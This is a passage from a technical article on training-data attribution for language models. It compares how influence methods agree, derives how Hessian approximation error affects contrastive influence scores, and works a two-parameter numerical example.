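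Different kinds of methods agreed little, and the rank correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. More surprisingly, so was the correlation between plain gradient similarity and a method that uses a Hessian. The Hessian method used the DataInf approximation, whose scores usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with gradient products in tests by Wei and colleagues.

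Yet the scores from one of these gradient methods predicted quite accurately which of two random documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking, but a full ranking consists of such pairwise comparisons. For each test example, their predictor fits a single weight, which can be negative, to the difference between two documents' scores. Its accuracy should therefore be about $(1+|\tau|)/2$, where Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. An accuracy of 80% would require a $\tau$ of about 0.6 or −0.6. High accuracy together with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two methods' rankings agree for some test examples and are reversed for others, in which case one method can't simply replace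 the other.

Two methods can both find relevant text even when their agreement is low. They may pick different sentences with the same construction, as the versions of K-FAC compared by Sindlinger and colleagues did. Low agreement matters less for cleaning a dataset than for identifying the document that caused an error. Schoenegger and Roth did not test contrastive scores, so it is unknown whether subtracting a reference would bring the rankings closer together.

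### Curvature error in a subtraction

Subtraction can make the approximation error worse, because a small difference between two large, inaccurate numbers is often useless. The following derivation, which is not a reported finding, shows that this problem applies only partly here.

Suppose the computed inverse Hessian is $H^{-1}+E$, where the matrix $E$ contains all the errors. The error in the contrastive score is then

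$$(g_q-g_r)^\top (H^{-1}+E)\,g_z - (g_q-g_r)^\top H^{-1}g_z = (g_q-g_r)^\top E\,g_z .$$

Let $g_q = s+a$ and $g_r = s+b$, where $s$ is the component the two outputs share. The error in the contrastive score becomes $(a-b)^\top E g_z$. The term $s^\top E g_z$, which may be most of the error in the plain score, cancels exactly. But the training gradient $g_z$ still contains the topic, and $E$ can turn part of it into an apparent contribution to the model's error.

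The earlier model with two parameters, where $g_q = (10, 1)$, $g_r = (10, -1)$ and the true Hessian is the identity, makes this concrete. Suppose the error matrix is

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table adds a long document that shares only the topic to the two earlier training examples.

| Training example | Gradient | Plain score, exact | Plain score, computed | Contrastive score, exact | Contrastive score, computed |
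|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (on topic only) | (3, 0) | 30 | 36.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Long document (on topic only) | (12, 0) | 120 | 146.4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| B (contains the error) | (0.5, 2) | 7 | 12.1 | 4 | 4.2 |

For the long document, subtraction reduces the error from 26.4 to 4.8, but that is still more than B's score, so the irrelevant document now ranks first. The top-left entry of $E$, which is the error in the curvature along the topic direction, has no effect on the contrastive scores. The wrong ranking comes from the off-diagonal entries, which mix the topic with the choice of place name. K-FAC could produce such errors because it ignores interactions between layers.

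Dividing each contrastive score by the length of the training gradient restores the right order in this example: B scores 2.0 and both on-topic documents score 0.4. This is another reason to use relative influence on the training side. Better curvature estimates should also help. Hong (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, found that they consistently improved influence scores in a controlled classification setting, but did not test contrasts.

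The cancellation also requires the same $E$ for both outputs. Using separate curvature fits or different random compressions of the gradients for the two influences makes their errors partly independent, so they no longer cancel. Suppose two scores of about 30 each have an independent error of 5%, or 1.5. Their difference then has an error of about 2.1, which is about half of the 4 points that separate B from an irrelevant document. Subtracting the query gradients first and computing a single score avoids this.
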